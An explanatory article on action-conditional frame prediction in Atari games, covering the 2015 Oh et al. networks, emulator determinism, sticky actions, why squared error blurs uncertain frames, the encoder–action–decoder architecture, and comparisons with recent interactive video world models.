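# Action-conditional frame prediction in Atari games and what it shows about learned world models

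## The task, the terms and the claims to be tested

Action-conditional frame prediction is the task of computing the next image of a video from the preceding images and the action a player has just taken. In a video game, the images are screens and the action is a joystick movement. Oh, Guo and colleagues (2015), in *Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games*, trained neural networks to do this for five games on the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Given a few real screens to start from, the networks could continue for about a hundred steps, and several hundred in some games, using their own predictions as input. The researchers knew of no earlier work that had made such long predictions on video of this size using a player's actions.

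Researchers use the term world model for a learned function that predicts how an environment changes in response to actions. In their survey *World Models* (2026), Zidan, Pan and colleagues still treat what counts as one as an open question. In reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from reward by trial and error, the term often means only a learned transition function, which takes the present state and an action and gives the next state, together with a predictor of the reward. Elsewhere it means a general simulator that can also predict what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The Atari networks are world models in the narrow sense, although those of 2015 do not predict reward. Someone who watches their predicted frames for a minute can easily decide too quickly whether they are anything more.

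### What goes in and what comes out

Pong is the easiest game to describe, although it was not among the five games. The player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and an opponent does the same on the far side. The network receives the last four frames and the action the player has chosen, and it predicts the next frame. Each frame is a screen image of 210 by 160 colour pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the four input frames contain 403,200 numbers and the predicted frame contains 100,800. The action is encoded as a row of numbers, one for each action available in the game, with a one for the chosen action and zeros for the rest.

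A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is and nothing about where it is going, which is why the network needs several. Two frames give direction and speed. What happened before the oldest of the four is out of reach, unless it left a mark on the screen. Researchers speak of partial observability when the visible frames do not contain everything that decides the next state. (Oh and colleagues also built a version that takes one frame at a time and carries a memory along.)

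Now feed the output back in. Write x for a real frame, p for a predicted one, a for an action and f for the trained network:

f(x1, x2, x3, x4, a4) = p5

f(x2, x3, x4, p5, a5) = p6

f(x3, x4, p5, p6, a6) = p7

From p9 onwards, the input contains no real frames. Such a chain of predictions is called a rollout, and its horizon is the number of steps it runs before someone compares it with the real game or resets it to real frames. The actions still come from a recording or a player, so one can give the same actions to the game and the network and compare the resulting frames. If the network draws the ball two pixels too low in p5, it predicts the ball's position in p6 from that wrong position, with no new real frame to correct the error.

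### The emulator and its clock

The real game runs in an emulator, a program that imitates the console. Oh and colleagues used the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2013) built on top of an older emulator named Stella. The console has 128 bytes of working memory and a palette of 128 colours. The joystick has three positions on each of two axes, and the player can hold any of the nine combinations with or without pressing the button, which gives 18 actions. Few games respond differently to all 18 at every moment. ALE can also save the complete state of the machine, meaning the memory, the registers and the address counters, and restore it later.

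In real time the emulator produces 60 frames a second. In the recordings of Oh and colleagues, the player chose an action every four frames, and the video keeps one frame in four. A step is one chosen action together with the frames it lasts, so a second of play has 15 steps. A rollout of 100 steps covers 6.7 seconds of play, or 400 emulator frames, and a rollout of 500 steps covers 33 seconds. Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games, allows a learning program 100,000 steps in each game, or an hour and 51 minutes of play (usually rounded to two hours). The interval between actions varies from paper to paper. Bellemare and colleagues had their own programs act every five frames, or twelve times a second, so 100 steps last 8.3 seconds.

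### The player, the network and the error

A policy is the rule by which a player, human or program, chooses actions. Gendron-Bellemare's doctoral thesis, *Fast, Scalable Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning in High Dimensional Domains* (2013), gives the usual formal definition, in which a policy assigns a probability to each action in every state. For example, always pressing "up" is a policy, and so is choosing between two actions by tossing a coin.

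Oh and colleagues recorded games played by a Deep Q-Network (DQN), which they had rebuilt from DeepMind's design. DQN takes the last four frames as input, estimates how much score will follow from each action, and chooses the action with the highest estimate, except for a fixed share of random moves. It never predicts what the next screen will look like, so it has no world model.

DQN and the frame predictor are both neural networks, which are long formulas with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to bring the output closer to a target. The parts that process images use convolution. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, say eight by eight pixels, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position, so the same grid responds to an edge or a ball wherever it appears. Later layers do the same with the results of earlier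 ones and respond to larger patterns.

The frame predictor's target is the frame the emulator produced, and its predictions are scored by squared error. This is the squared difference between each pixel's predicted and real values, summed or averaged over the image's 33,600 pixels. With values between 0 and 1, a pixel that is off by 0.1 contributes 0.01 and a pixel that is off by 0.5 contributes 0.25, so one error of 0.5 counts as much as 25 errors of 0.1. A ball drawn beside its true position adds error both where the network drew it and where it should have been.

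### Why people wanted such models

The simplest use of such a model is planning, which means trying several courses of action in the model and then playing the best one. Bellemare and colleagues tested planning with a perfect model by letting search programs use the emulator itself. Even then planning is hard, because with 18 actions and 60 frames a second, an exhaustive search one second ahead would take about 10^75 simulation steps. A method called UCT, which concentrates on the more promising branches, scored 5,132 in the submarine game Seaquest, where the best of their learning programs scored 665. On 49 of 55 games, either UCT or a simpler search did better than the learning programs and the simple baselines, though each choice of action took around 15 seconds. Nobody can save and restore the state of a street or a robot arm, so planning there would need a learned model in place of the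 emulator, and that model would also have to predict the reward. An anonymous reviewer of *Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games* regretted that the networks predicted only frames, since with rewards added they could have been used for planning. The researchers agreed that this was the natural next step.

Frame prediction can also guide exploration. A program that learns by trial must sometimes do something new, and random moves are a slow way of finding it. Oh and colleagues instead had a network predict the next frame for every possible action and picked the action whose frame looked least like the recent ones. In Freeway, where the player earns a reward by crossing lanes of traffic to the top of the screen, random exploration needed about 460,000 steps, or eight and a half hours of play, to reach the first reward. Exploration guided by the predictions needed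 86 steps, or under six seconds. The same reviewer pointed out that if the model learns from recordings of an ordinary DQN, the comparison leaves out the exploring that the DQN has already done. The researchers confirmed that they had trained the model beforehand on fixed recordings, and replied that nothing prevented training it alongside the player.

A learned world model could also reduce the amount of real play an agent needs. Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *On Learning to Think* (2015), describes using a world model to replace real-world trials with "mental" ones that take fewer resources. This saving matters somewhat less on Atari, since ALE can emulate up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times the speed of the console. But the games stand in for cars and robots, where trials can't be sped up and a bad one may damage something.

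The idea was old by 2015. Schmidhuber and Huber (1991), in *Learning to generate artificial fovea trajectories for target detection*, had a controller search a scene for a target by moving a small window (the artificial fovea), helped by a model that predicted what the window would show next. For Atari, Bellemare, Veness and Bowling (2013), in *Bayesian Learning of Recursively Factored Environments*, divided the screen into patches and predicted each one from its neighbours and the last action. Bellemare, Veness and Talvitie (2014), in *Skip Context Tree Switching*, added a way to ignore irrelevant neighbours. Both papers aimed mainly to predict the next step. When Gendron-Bellemare used the 2013 patch model to predict 90 steps of Pong, it got about four frames exactly right on average, a little over a quarter of a second of play.

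### What "understanding the game" may mean

Someone who watches a long rollout and concludes that the model understands the game may be making any of five claims, and different evidence would count against each.

1. The model predicts well under its training player's policy. The test games come from the same player that supplied the recordings, say a DQN that nearly always gets its paddle to the ball. The claim is that the predicted frames match the real ones when that player is at the controls. It needs a horizon to be definite, since a model may be right about the next frame and wrong about the hundredth.

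2. The model predicts well under other actions. Start from the same frames of Pong and change what the joystick does: leave the paddle still while the ball goes past, or jerk it up and down at random. The claim is that the predicted frames still match what the emulator produces for those actions, however seldom the training player chose them.

3. A new player can learn in the model. The player practises on predictions, never touching the emulator, and afterwards plays the real game. The measure here is the score in the real game. Gendron-Bellemare, drawing on an argument by Joseph and colleagues, notes that accuracy and usefulness can come apart when no available model can represent the environment exactly: the best policy may not come from the most accurate model.

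4. The model encodes the game's state. On an Atari console "state" has a definite meaning, because it is what ALE writes down when it saves a game. The 128 bytes of memory come to 1,024 bits, whereas a single screen takes 235,200 bits to write out pixel by pixel. For Pong the state includes the position and motion of the ball, the places of the two paddles and the score. The claim is that these quantities are present among the numbers inside the network, in a form from which one can recover them. It concerns the inside of the network, whatever the pictures look like.

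5. The model has the rules, so that it copes with situations it never saw. The rules of Pong fix how the ball bounces and when a player scores, and they hold for any arrangement of ball and paddles, including arrangements that occur in no recording. One could change the saved state of the emulator by hand, put the ball where no game in the recordings had ever brought it, and let the emulator and the model both carry on from there. The claim is that the two would still agree.

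## Choosing what to predict: why Atari is easier than natural video

Checking any of the five claims means comparing a predicted frame with the one the game produced. This comparison is fair only if the game could not just as easily have produced a different frame. On the Atari 2600, anyone who can read the console's memory can almost always rule out other frames, but a network that sees only the screen can do so less reliably.

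An Atari game is deterministic: each state of the machine and each joystick input lead to exactly one next state. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, trace this to the hardware. The console had no source of entropy, meaning nothing from which a program could have drawn a truly random number, and the emulator starts every game in the same state. The state itself is small: it comes down to the console's 128 bytes of memory, a figure that Farama repeats in the current ALE documentation. The emulator also keeps registers and timers, but according to Machado and colleagues the memory and the joystick inputs are enough to infer the next state. The only other ingredient is the program on the cartridge, two to four kilobytes that never change. (In one passage they write that "almost all" games are deterministic, so a few exceptions may exist.)

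An Atari frame has 100,800 values, nearly 800 for each of the console's 128 bytes of memory. Much of this data is redundant because each pixel's three values encode one of only 128 colours. The frame predictor works from the picture, although the memory determines what happens next.

### The Brute and sticky actions

Some of the same researchers had written a program, the Brute, to test how well a player could do by exploiting determinism alone. It stores every sequence of actions and screens it has encountered in a branching tree, with the rewards along each branch. Because the same actions from the same start always give the same result, one trial of a branch is enough to measure its exact value. The Brute replays the best sequence it has found so far and occasionally inserts a random action to search for a better sequence. It cannot handle situations outside the tree, but in an early comparison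 it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Machado and colleagues then added randomness to the emulator through "sticky actions". At each frame, the emulator has a 0.25 probability of ignoring the player's new action and repeating the previous one. The disturbance is mild, since the new action takes effect at once 75% of the time and one frame late 19% of the time. The average delay is a third of a frame, or about six thousandths of a second. They ran the Brute and DQN on five games for 50 million frames each, with and without sticky actions, and averaged the scores of the last 100 episodes.

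| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without randomness, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. It hardly scored at all in Freeway, presumably because lucky crossings are so rare that it had little to memorise. With sticky actions, its scores in Asterix and Seaquest fell to about the level of random play, which Bellemare and colleagues had measured at 288 and 108 points under somewhat different conditions. This is because sticky actions can delay the changes of action in a memorised sequence. If a sequence has ten such changes, all ten take effect on time in only 5.6% of attempts,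 and after one late change the rest of the sequence may no longer fit the game. DQN lost at most 11% of its score because it chooses each action from the current screens.

Determinism causes the same problem for anyone recording games to train a frame predictor. From the same starting state, a DQN without random moves would play the same game every time, so a recording of 500,000 frames would contain one game repeated over and over. The test frames would be copies of training frames, and a network could predict them by memorizing the training data. The random moves that Oh and colleagues forced on their player make the recorded games differ.

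Those random moves leave the prediction task deterministic, because the network receives the action the player took, random or not. With sticky actions, however, the network would receive the action the player chose while the emulator might still be executing the previous one. The new action could take effect in any of the step's four frames or not at all, so a paddle that was standing still could end the step in any of five places.

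### What squared error does with several possible frames

Suppose that a pixel will have the value v1 with probability p1, v2 with probability p2, and so on, and that the network must settle on one number g. Write m for the average of the possible values, each weighted by its probability. The expected squared error is

Σ pi (vi − g)² = Σ pi (vi − m)² + (m − g)²

The cross term drops out because deviations from an average cancel. The first term on the right does not depend on g, so the network minimizes the error by choosing g = m, which makes the second term zero. Squared error adds up pixel by pixel, so the best prediction for the whole frame is the average of the possible next frames. If only one frame is possible, the average is that frame and the error can fall to zero, but if several are possible, the average is usually a picture that the game never displays.

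Suppose a ball of eight pixels with brightness 1 appears on a black background in one of two places that do not overlap, with equal probability. The average frame has two half-bright balls. It is wrong by 0.5 in each of 16 pixels, so its total squared error is 4. A network that draws one sharp ball has no error half of the time. The other half, its squared error is 16, with 8 from the ball it drew in the wrong place and 8 from the ball it left out, so its average is 8. Drawing no ball also gives a squared error of 8.

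If the ball is equally likely to be in any of ten places, the average frame shows ten balls, each with a brightness of 0.1. The eight pixels where the ball actually is are each off by 0.9 and add 6.48 to the squared error. The 72 pixels in the other nine places are each off by 0.1 and add 0.72, for a total of 7.2.

| Equally likely places | Average frame | One sharp ball | No ball |
|---|---|---|---|
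| 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 14.4 | 8 |

If the ball could be in any of n places, the average prediction has an expected squared error of 8(1 − 1/n), and a sharp ball has exactly twice that. With ten places, the error is 7.2 for the average, 8 for an empty screen and 14.4 for a sharp ball, so the only prediction that looks like Pong is by far the worst. The average has the lowest error, but it shows the ball so faintly that a person watching the rollout would say it had vanished, even though the training had worked as intended.

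If the ball is in one place with probability 0.9 and in another with probability 0.1, the average frame has an expected squared error of 1.44, compared with 1.6 for a frame that shows a sharp ball in the more likely place. A little uncertainty therefore adds little error and blurs the predicted frame only slightly.

Chiappa, Racaniere and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Environment Simulators*, describe the same limitation in terms of probability. Minimising squared error amounts to assuming that the real frame is the predicted frame plus random noise, drawn from a bell curve around zero. Under this assumption the real frame is always a slightly speckled version of the one predicted frame, and nothing in it can express "here or there". (Some later models choose one of the possible futures instead of averaging them.)

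### Hidden counters

The derivation depends on what is possible given the network's input, which is the last few frames. Even if the emulator has exactly one next state, several may be consistent with that input, because different memory states can produce the same four frames. This partial observability takes several forms on Atari.

Flicker is the most harmless. Some games draw an object only in every other frame, since the glow of a 1970s television screen lasted long enough to hide the gaps. Machado and colleagues describe the usual remedy, merging two successive frames into one. Without it, a recording that keeps every fourth frame could lose such an object completely, because the object may not be drawn in any of the frames it keeps.

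Events timed by a counter are harder to predict. Oh and colleagues observed that the enemies in Space Invaders stand still and move only after nine steps. Suppose they stay in one place for nine frames and nothing else on the screen shows how long they have been there. The network with a four-frame input can identify the first three frames of each stay, because the last move is still in view. From the fourth frame to the ninth, all four input frames show the enemies in the same place, so these six situations look identical, though only the last comes just before a move. The prediction that minimises squared error in all six is therefore five-sixths of the old picture and one-sixth of the new one, even though the timing of the move is fixed. The researchers' other network, which carries a memory from frame to frame and had processed the last 11 real frames before it began to predict, predicted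 the move more accurately.

In Seaquest, new objects enter from the left or the right, and Oh and colleagues wrote that they do so randomly. An anonymous reviewer was "not sure this is completely true", adding that it certainly looks random. If Seaquest is like nearly all the other games, the reviewer was right, because a console without a source of entropy must compute the next arrival from its memory and the joystick input. But the networks could not tell from the pixels what would come next, so the arrivals were effectively random to them. They produced new objects with reasonable shapes and movements, but not necessarily the ones in the real game.

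That result is better than expected from averaging alone, since an average over many possible arrivals should be a faint smear. This is possibly because the smear becomes input for the next step in a rollout. The training frames contain complete objects and no smears, so the network may turn a faint shape at the edge into the complete object it most resembles. The resulting frame then looks realistic but doesn't match what happens in the game.

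In principle, a longer memory could remove even this uncertainty. Every game starts in the same state, so the complete list of actions since the start determines everything that follows, including the arrivals in Seaquest. The Brute used this to get its scores, but it only looked up sequences it had already tried. A frame predictor would have to learn how the program turns a long history into the next arrival, using frames that show little of its computation. The two networks of 2015 had far shorter histories as input, with one given four frames and the other starting from 11.

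### What else makes Atari easy

Determinism tends to get the credit for everything that makes these games predictable, and several other properties have nothing to do with it.

Most of an Atari screen stays the same from one frame to the next. Bellemare and colleagues removed a game's background by counting the colours at each pixel over 18,000 frames, a method that works only when the camera does not move. When the background is fixed, a network can predict most pixels correctly by copying the previous frame, without learning anything about the game. The moving objects can be tiny, such as an eight-pixel ball that covers 0.02% of the screen. Oh and colleagues compared their networks with a version that did not receive the action. Except in Seaquest, the difference in squared error was not large, because the object the player controls occupies so little of the image.

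The moving shapes are also simple. A car in Freeway is a patch of flat colour that looks the same as it crosses the screen. Light and shadow don't alter it, so predicting it mostly means moving a known patch by a few pixels. A frame may contain tens of such objects, but only a few kinds.

An Atari recording contains the exact joystick position at every step, one of 3 to 18 possibilities, so the network never has to infer from the pictures what the player did.

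Finally, Atari data are quick to generate. At 6,000 emulator frames a second, ALE needs five or six minutes to produce 500,000 frames when keeping one frame in four, not counting the time DQN needs to choose its actions. The test games run on the same cartridge as the training games, so they have the same rules and shapes. Researchers can also save and restore the emulator's state to try every action from the same moment and record each result, whereas an ordinary video shows only what happened once.

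Other games lack some of these advantages. Chiappa and colleagues kept the five games used in 2015 (Freeway, Ms Pacman, Qbert, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and added five that they expected to be difficult. In Riverraid the background scrolls, so new scenery keeps entering the picture. Pong, Breakout and Fishing Derby depend on a small ball or a thin line, and Bowling requires very long predictions. They also tested a car-racing simulator and mazes seen from the player's viewpoint. In the mazes, turning changes nearly every pixel. Because the mazes were randomly generated, a network could not learn from other mazes what lay around the next corner. The researchers reported that their approach could be adapted to both environments, where every action was still recorded.

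### Natural video

A film of a street has none of these advantages. Whether a car turns left depends on a driver who is out of view. When the camera moves, the whole picture shifts, and leaves, wet asphalt and faces have fine texture that changes with the light. Nobody has recorded the actions. Seaquest also has hidden causes, but unlike those in the street, they fit in 128 bytes of memory that a researcher can read and compare with the prediction.

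*WorldRoamBench* (Xu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Genie, a series of models from Google DeepMind, initially worked around missing action labels by learning a set of hidden actions from unlabelled video. Today's interactive video models accept keyboard commands and generate convincing landscapes in real time. Their predictions are harder to check than predictions on Atari, because someone first has to supply the true outcome.

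*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of the field, describes Physics-IQ, a test that gives a model the beginning of a real recording and compares the model's continuation with what happened next. On Atari, if the model is given the full state, any mismatch with the emulator is an error. In real video, a mismatch may also mean that the first few seconds allowed more than one outcome, so a model can miss the recorded outcome without breaking any law of physics. The survey notes that a thorough test of interventions would need logged actions along with real outcomes, which every Atari recording has.

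The other way is to build an emulator for the purpose. In *WMEval*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) made nine scenes in Unity, software for building 3D games, and carried out the same actions in Unity and in six interactive video models. Unity computes the position and speed of every object, so it can serve as the reference, as ALE does for Atari. In one scene, a rolling ball hits something, an object topples, and a cascade follows. Project Genie, Google's interactive model, preserved the complete chain in 3 of 15 runs. The reference videos passed in 13 of 15, and since they are correct by construction, the two failures roughly indicate how often the automatic judge errs. On questions about single stages of the chain, Project Genie's videos scored 90% and Unity's scored 100%.

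Billiards is the scene closest to Pong. The ball ended up 0.83 metres from its correct position in Project Genie's video and 0.45 metres away in the video from Matrix-Game 2.0, an open model. The momentum and energy of the balls were off by 27% and 23% of their peak values, compared with an error of about 5% when Hu and colleagues measured Unity's own video with the same tools. In the car scene, Project Genie's car made the instructed turn but overshot the end point by 9.4 metres. In Matrix-Game 2.0's video, the car stayed parked and the camera moved past it.

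The billiard physics in Unity is deterministic, so randomness in the reference cannot explain these errors. Two other differences from Atari probably matter more. First, the models start from a single image, which does not show the friction of the table or the weight of the balls, so several outcomes may fit it equally well. Second, the test does not train the models on its nine scenes, whereas Oh and colleagues trained a separate network for each game on hours of that game. Because the 2015 networks had a much easier task, the comparison does not show that they understood physics better than Project Genie.

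Long runs and a moving camera require a model to keep track of things that are out of view, which Atari games mostly do not. In Pong the paddles and the ball stay on screen, but when a player walks through a landscape, nearly everything eventually leaves the screen. Xu and colleagues tested more than ten interactive models in over 1,000 cases, each with 10 to 60 seconds of continuous keyboard control. None did reliably well on action following, visual quality, physics and memory together, and memory deteriorated most sharply as the runs grew longer. A player who walks away from a house and returns often finds a different house. *WBench* (Ying, Hu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found no model among 20 that was strong on all five of its dimensions.

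Video models score much higher on other tests. The *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026), published by the developers of a rival model, lists results on WorldModelBench, which checks generated videos for five kinds of physical violation, such as objects that pass through each other or ignore gravity. Google's Veo 3 scores 4.80 out of 5, OpenAI's Sora 2 scores 4.84, and Kling 2.6 scores 5. Most of these are not the models that Hu and colleagues tested, but the main difference is in what the tests measure. Many different videos can pass WorldModelBench, because it only checks whether a video breaks a law of physics. WMEval checks whether a particular action in a particular scene had the right consequence, and there is only one right answer. If a billiard ball rolls naturally to the wrong place, the video can pass the first test but not the second. The Atari work used the second kind of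 test from the start, which was possible because the emulator supplies the answer for every frame.

### Recording the games

For each game, Oh and colleagues had their DQN play with a 30% probability of a random action at each step. They recorded about 500,000 frames for training, a little over nine hours of play at 15 frames a second, and 50,000 for testing. They kept the full resolution and colour, subtracted mean pixel values and divided by 255. Chiappa and colleagues used 20% random actions and recorded five million frames for training, which would be almost four days of play at the same frame rate, and a million for testing. They used the larger training set to prevent strong overfitting.

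In later work on the Atari 100k benchmark, world models learn from only 100,000 steps per game, a fifth as many as in 2015 and a fiftieth as many as in 2017. These steps come from an agent that starts out unable to play, rather than one already trained, so the data includes its poor early games.

The share of random actions overstates how often the player departs from DQN's choice, because a random draw sometimes lands on the action DQN would have chosen anyway. In a game with three actions this happens a third of the time, so choosing 30% of actions at random changes only 20% of them. With 18 actions, it changes about 28%.

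Long departures from DQN's habits are much rarer still. With 30% random actions, the probability that ten moves in a row, or two-thirds of a second of play, are all random is 0.3 to the tenth power, about six in a million, so 500,000 steps should contain about three such stretches. With 20% random actions, the probability falls to one in ten million, and even five million steps contain only half a stretch on average. The 2017 recording is ten times longer than the 2015 one but probably contains fewer long stretches of random play. It has more of DQN's normal play with isolated random actions, and a model trained on this can predict poorly for a player with other habits.

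Early screens also fill most of the frames in a recording, because every game starts with them and only a good or lucky one reaches the later levels. Another reviewer of the paper by Oh and colleagues asked whether they had removed frames to balance the stages of a game, since early and late screens can look very different. The researchers promised more details of the training, but their published description of the data doesn't mention balancing.

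## Building the network: encoder, action layer, decoder

A recording of 500,000 frames supplies almost as many training examples, each made up of four frames, an action and the frame that followed. Oh and colleagues used these examples to train a network with three parts. The encoder reduces the four frames to a list of 2,048 numbers, the action layer changes this list according to the action, and the decoder produces a prediction of the next frame from the changed list. The layer sizes are the same in all five games.

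In Freeway, the player's chicken walks up across the lanes of traffic and reappears at the bottom after passing the top edge. In a rollout that Oh and colleagues show, this happens between steps 256 and 257, and the network predicts it correctly. By then, the network's four input frames are all its own predictions, and they show the chicken close to the top.

### Encoding the frames

The four frames enter as a stack of 12 colour planes, three per frame. The first convolutional layer slides 64 different grids of weights across the stack, two pixels at a time. Each grid measures eight by eight pixels and covers all 12 planes, so it has 768 weights and can compare the same piece of road at four successive moments. For example, one grid might respond to the edge of a car moving right, and another to the same edge moving left. The layer then sets negative results to zero. Without a step like this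 between them, several layers could compute only what a single layer can.

Three more convolutional layers follow, and each roughly halves the height and width of the maps it receives.

| Layer | Grids or units | Output | Numbers in output | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | | 12 × 210 × 160 | 403,200 | |
| Convolution 1 | 64 of 8 × 8 | 64 × 102 × 78 | 509,184 | 49,152 |
| Convolution 2 | 128 of 6 × 6 | 128 × 50 × 38 | 243,200 | 294,912 |
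| Convolution 3 | 128 of 6 × 6 | 128 × 24 × 18 | 55,296 | 589,824 |
| Convolution 4 | 128 of 4 × 4 | 128 × 11 × 8 | 11,264 | 262,144 |
| Fully connected | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 23.1 million |
| Action layer | 2,048 factors | 2,048 | 2,048 | 8.4 million |
| Fully connected | 11,264 | 128 × 11 × 8 | 11,264 | 23.1 million |
| Deconvolution 1 | 128 of 4 × 4 | 128 × 24 × 18 | 55,296 | 262,144 |
| Deconvolution 2 | 128 of 6 × 6 | 128 × 50 × 38 | 243,200 | 589,824 |
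| Deconvolution 3 | 128 of 6 × 6 | 128 × 102 × 78 | 1,018,368 | 589,824 |
| Deconvolution 4 | 3 of 8 × 8 | 3 × 210 × 160 | 100,800 | 24,576 |

The intermediate map sizes follow from the padding (extra zeros around the edge) that Chiappa and colleagues give for grids of the same size. The weight counts assume 18 actions and exclude biases, the constants that most layers add to their sums.

Each number in the fourth layer's output depends on a patch of 62 by 62 pixels. That patch can cover the chicken and the cars near it, but the screen is 210 pixels high. The deconvolutions have the same reach, so in a network made only of these eight layers, a pixel could influence the next frame no more than about 60 pixels away. The chicken's jump from top to bottom is longer than that, so the network needs the fully connected layers to predict it, because every output there depends on every input. These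 two layers contain about four-fifths of the network's 57 million weights.

The encoder produces a code of 2,048 numbers, twice the number of bits in the console's memory. In Freeway, the code must include everything that varies on the screen, such as the positions of the chicken and each car, and the score. It doesn't need to include the road, because the decoder can store unchanging scenery in its weights.

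### The action layer

Write h for the code, a for the action's row of zeros and a single one, and g for the changed code that goes to the decoder. In its full form the action layer computes

g[i] = Σj Σl W[i, j, l] · h[j] · a[l] + b[i]

W is a three-way tensor with one weight for every combination of an output number i, an input number j and an action l. Each action therefore has its own table of 2,048 by 2,048 weights. Because a is zero except at the chosen action, the layer multiplies the code by that action's table alone. With 18 actions, W has 2,048 × 2,048 × 18 = 75,497,472 weights, more than the rest of the network combined.

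Using a separate table for each action also wastes data. If DQN never chooses a certain action itself, that action occurs only as a random move, in about one step in 60, or 8,300 of 500,000. From those examples alone, the network would have to learn how everything on the screen moves after that action, including objects that move the same way whatever the joystick does.

Oh and colleagues therefore replaced the block with three smaller tables, a factoring they took from Taylor and Hinton's 2009 model of motion styles:

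g = Wdec (Wenc h ⊙ Wa a) + b

The sign ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number. The layer works in three steps:

1. Wenc turns the code into 2,048 new numbers, called factors.
2. Wa supplies 2,048 multipliers for the chosen action, and the layer multiplies each factor by its own multiplier.
3. Wdec mixes the results into the changed code.

Wenc and Wdec have 4,194,304 weights each and Wa has 36,864, for a total of 8,425,472, about a ninth of the full block. Freeway has only three actions, so its full block would have had 12.6 million weights and the saving is modest.

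All actions now share the two large tables and differ only in their multipliers. A factor with the same multiplier for every action can move the cars, and one whose multiplier changes sign between "up" and "down" can move the chicken. We would have to inspect the trained factors to find out whether they specialize in this way. Networks that multiply the outputs of two units are called gated networks. According to *Gated networks* (Sigaud, Masson and colleagues, 2015), researchers first used them to learn how two inputs, such as the pixels of two images, are related.

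### Why multiply?

A simpler method is to append the action to the code and feed the longer list into an ordinary layer. *MetaSDF* (2020), a paper on representing shapes with neural networks, shows that this changes only the layer's biases. The weights attached to the appended numbers produce a sum that depends only on those numbers, so "up" adds the same list of numbers whatever the picture shows.

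A code with three units, one for each height at which the chicken can stand, shows why this is a problem. The code is (1, 0, 0) when the chicken is low, (0, 1, 0) in the middle and (0, 0, 1) when it is high. "Stay" should leave the code alone and "up" should move the one along by a place. If the layer appends the action, its output is M h + u, where M is the same for all actions and u depends only on the action. Subtracting the output for "stay" from the output for "up" removes M h:

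chicken low: u(up) − u(stay) = (0, 1, 0) − (1, 0, 0) = (−1, 1, 0)

chicken in the middle: u(up) − u(stay) = (0, 0, 1) − (0, 1, 0) = (0, −1, 1)

The two lines have the same left side but different right sides, so no choice of weights can satisfy both. A layer with a table for each action can, since the table for "stay" copies the code and the table for "up" shifts it.

Appending the action can still work if another layer follows. A unit that computes max(0, middle + up − 1) is active only when the chicken is in the middle and the player presses "up", and the next layer can turn this into "high". But the network then has to learn units for the combinations of position and action.

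*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) points out that networks of this type, when the condition is appended, can approximate a product of two continuous quantities but never represent it exactly. This limit matters for continuous controls such as a steering wheel or a robot arm. An Atari action is either on or off, so the network can compute the product exactly: max(0, h + Ka − K) equals h when a is 1 and zero when a is 0, provided K is at least as large as h can get. For Atari, then, the argument for multiplying is that it takes fewer units and may be easier to learn. *On the Modularity of Hypernetworks* (2020) notes that multiplicative networks strictly extend ordinary ones, but that the literature had no general theoretical guarantee of a clear advantage.

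One anonymous reviewer asked whether Oh and colleagues had tested the advantage of multiplying, and another wanted the appending version as a baseline. The researchers replied that their model did consistently better than an otherwise identical one that appended the action at the encoder's fully connected layer. When they also cut the decoder to a single fully connected layer, the appending model became much worse and failed to tell the actions apart, while the multiplying model still handled them well. This fits the three-unit example, because the shorter decoder has fewer layers in which to combine action and position. However, the reply gives no figures, and the published paper doesn't include the comparison. The paper's only baseline that appends the action also lacks convolution and takes only one frame, so its failures could have other causes.

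### Drawing the next frame

The decoder's fully connected layer expands the changed code into 128 maps of 11 by 8 numbers, which four deconvolutional layers then enlarge. A deconvolution reverses the sliding grid. It multiplies a grid of weights by each number in the small map, places the resulting grids on a larger map, each shifted two pixels from its neighbour, and adds them where they overlap. The last layer produces the red, green and blue planes of the predicted frame.

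When the chicken is at the top of the road, the changed code must represent it at the bottom, where the decoder then draws it. Two baselines fail at this. The same network without the action input predicts the cars but not the chicken. In Seaquest, the submarine disappears from this network's predictions after a few steps, as one would expect if it averages over the places the unknown action might have taken the submarine. The other baseline, a network without convolution, receives the action but predicts neither the cars nor the chicken's jump.

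Predicting the jump shows knowledge of a rule only in a modest sense. A good DQN crosses the road about 30 times in a game of about 2,000 steps, so the recording should contain thousands of these jumps. Predicting another one in the same place is evidence for the first of the five claims, accuracy under the training player's policy, but little evidence for the fifth.

### Four frames or a memory

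Unlike the feedforward network described so far, the recurrent version encodes one frame at a time and feeds the resulting 2,048 numbers into a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer. This layer has 2,048 memory cells that carry values from step to step. At each step, it computes three "gates" for every cell, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply the cell's stored value, the new value being added, and the cell's output, respectively. A cell whose first gate stays near 1 can hold a value for a long time. The LSTM adds about 34 million weights, bringing the total to around 91 million.

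The feedforward network places objects more precisely than the recurrent one. In an example from Ms Pacman, Oh and colleagues show the player's figure moving right along a corridor towards a crossroads. By the fourth predicted frame, the real figure has reached the crossroads, but the recurrent network draws it one or two pixels off, still in the corridor. When the player presses "up", the real figure turns upwards, while the predicted one has a wall above it and continues right. After that, the predicted game bears little resemblance to the real one, although the recurrent network responded correctly for the position it had drawn. The initial mistake would hardly have affected the squared error at the fourth frame.

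The researchers suspect that the difference lies in where each network compares successive frames. The feedforward network compares them pixel by pixel in its first layer, while the recurrent network compares them only after the encoder has compressed each frame into a code without a spatial layout. This is plausible because the two networks are otherwise the same, but the researchers give only one example as evidence.

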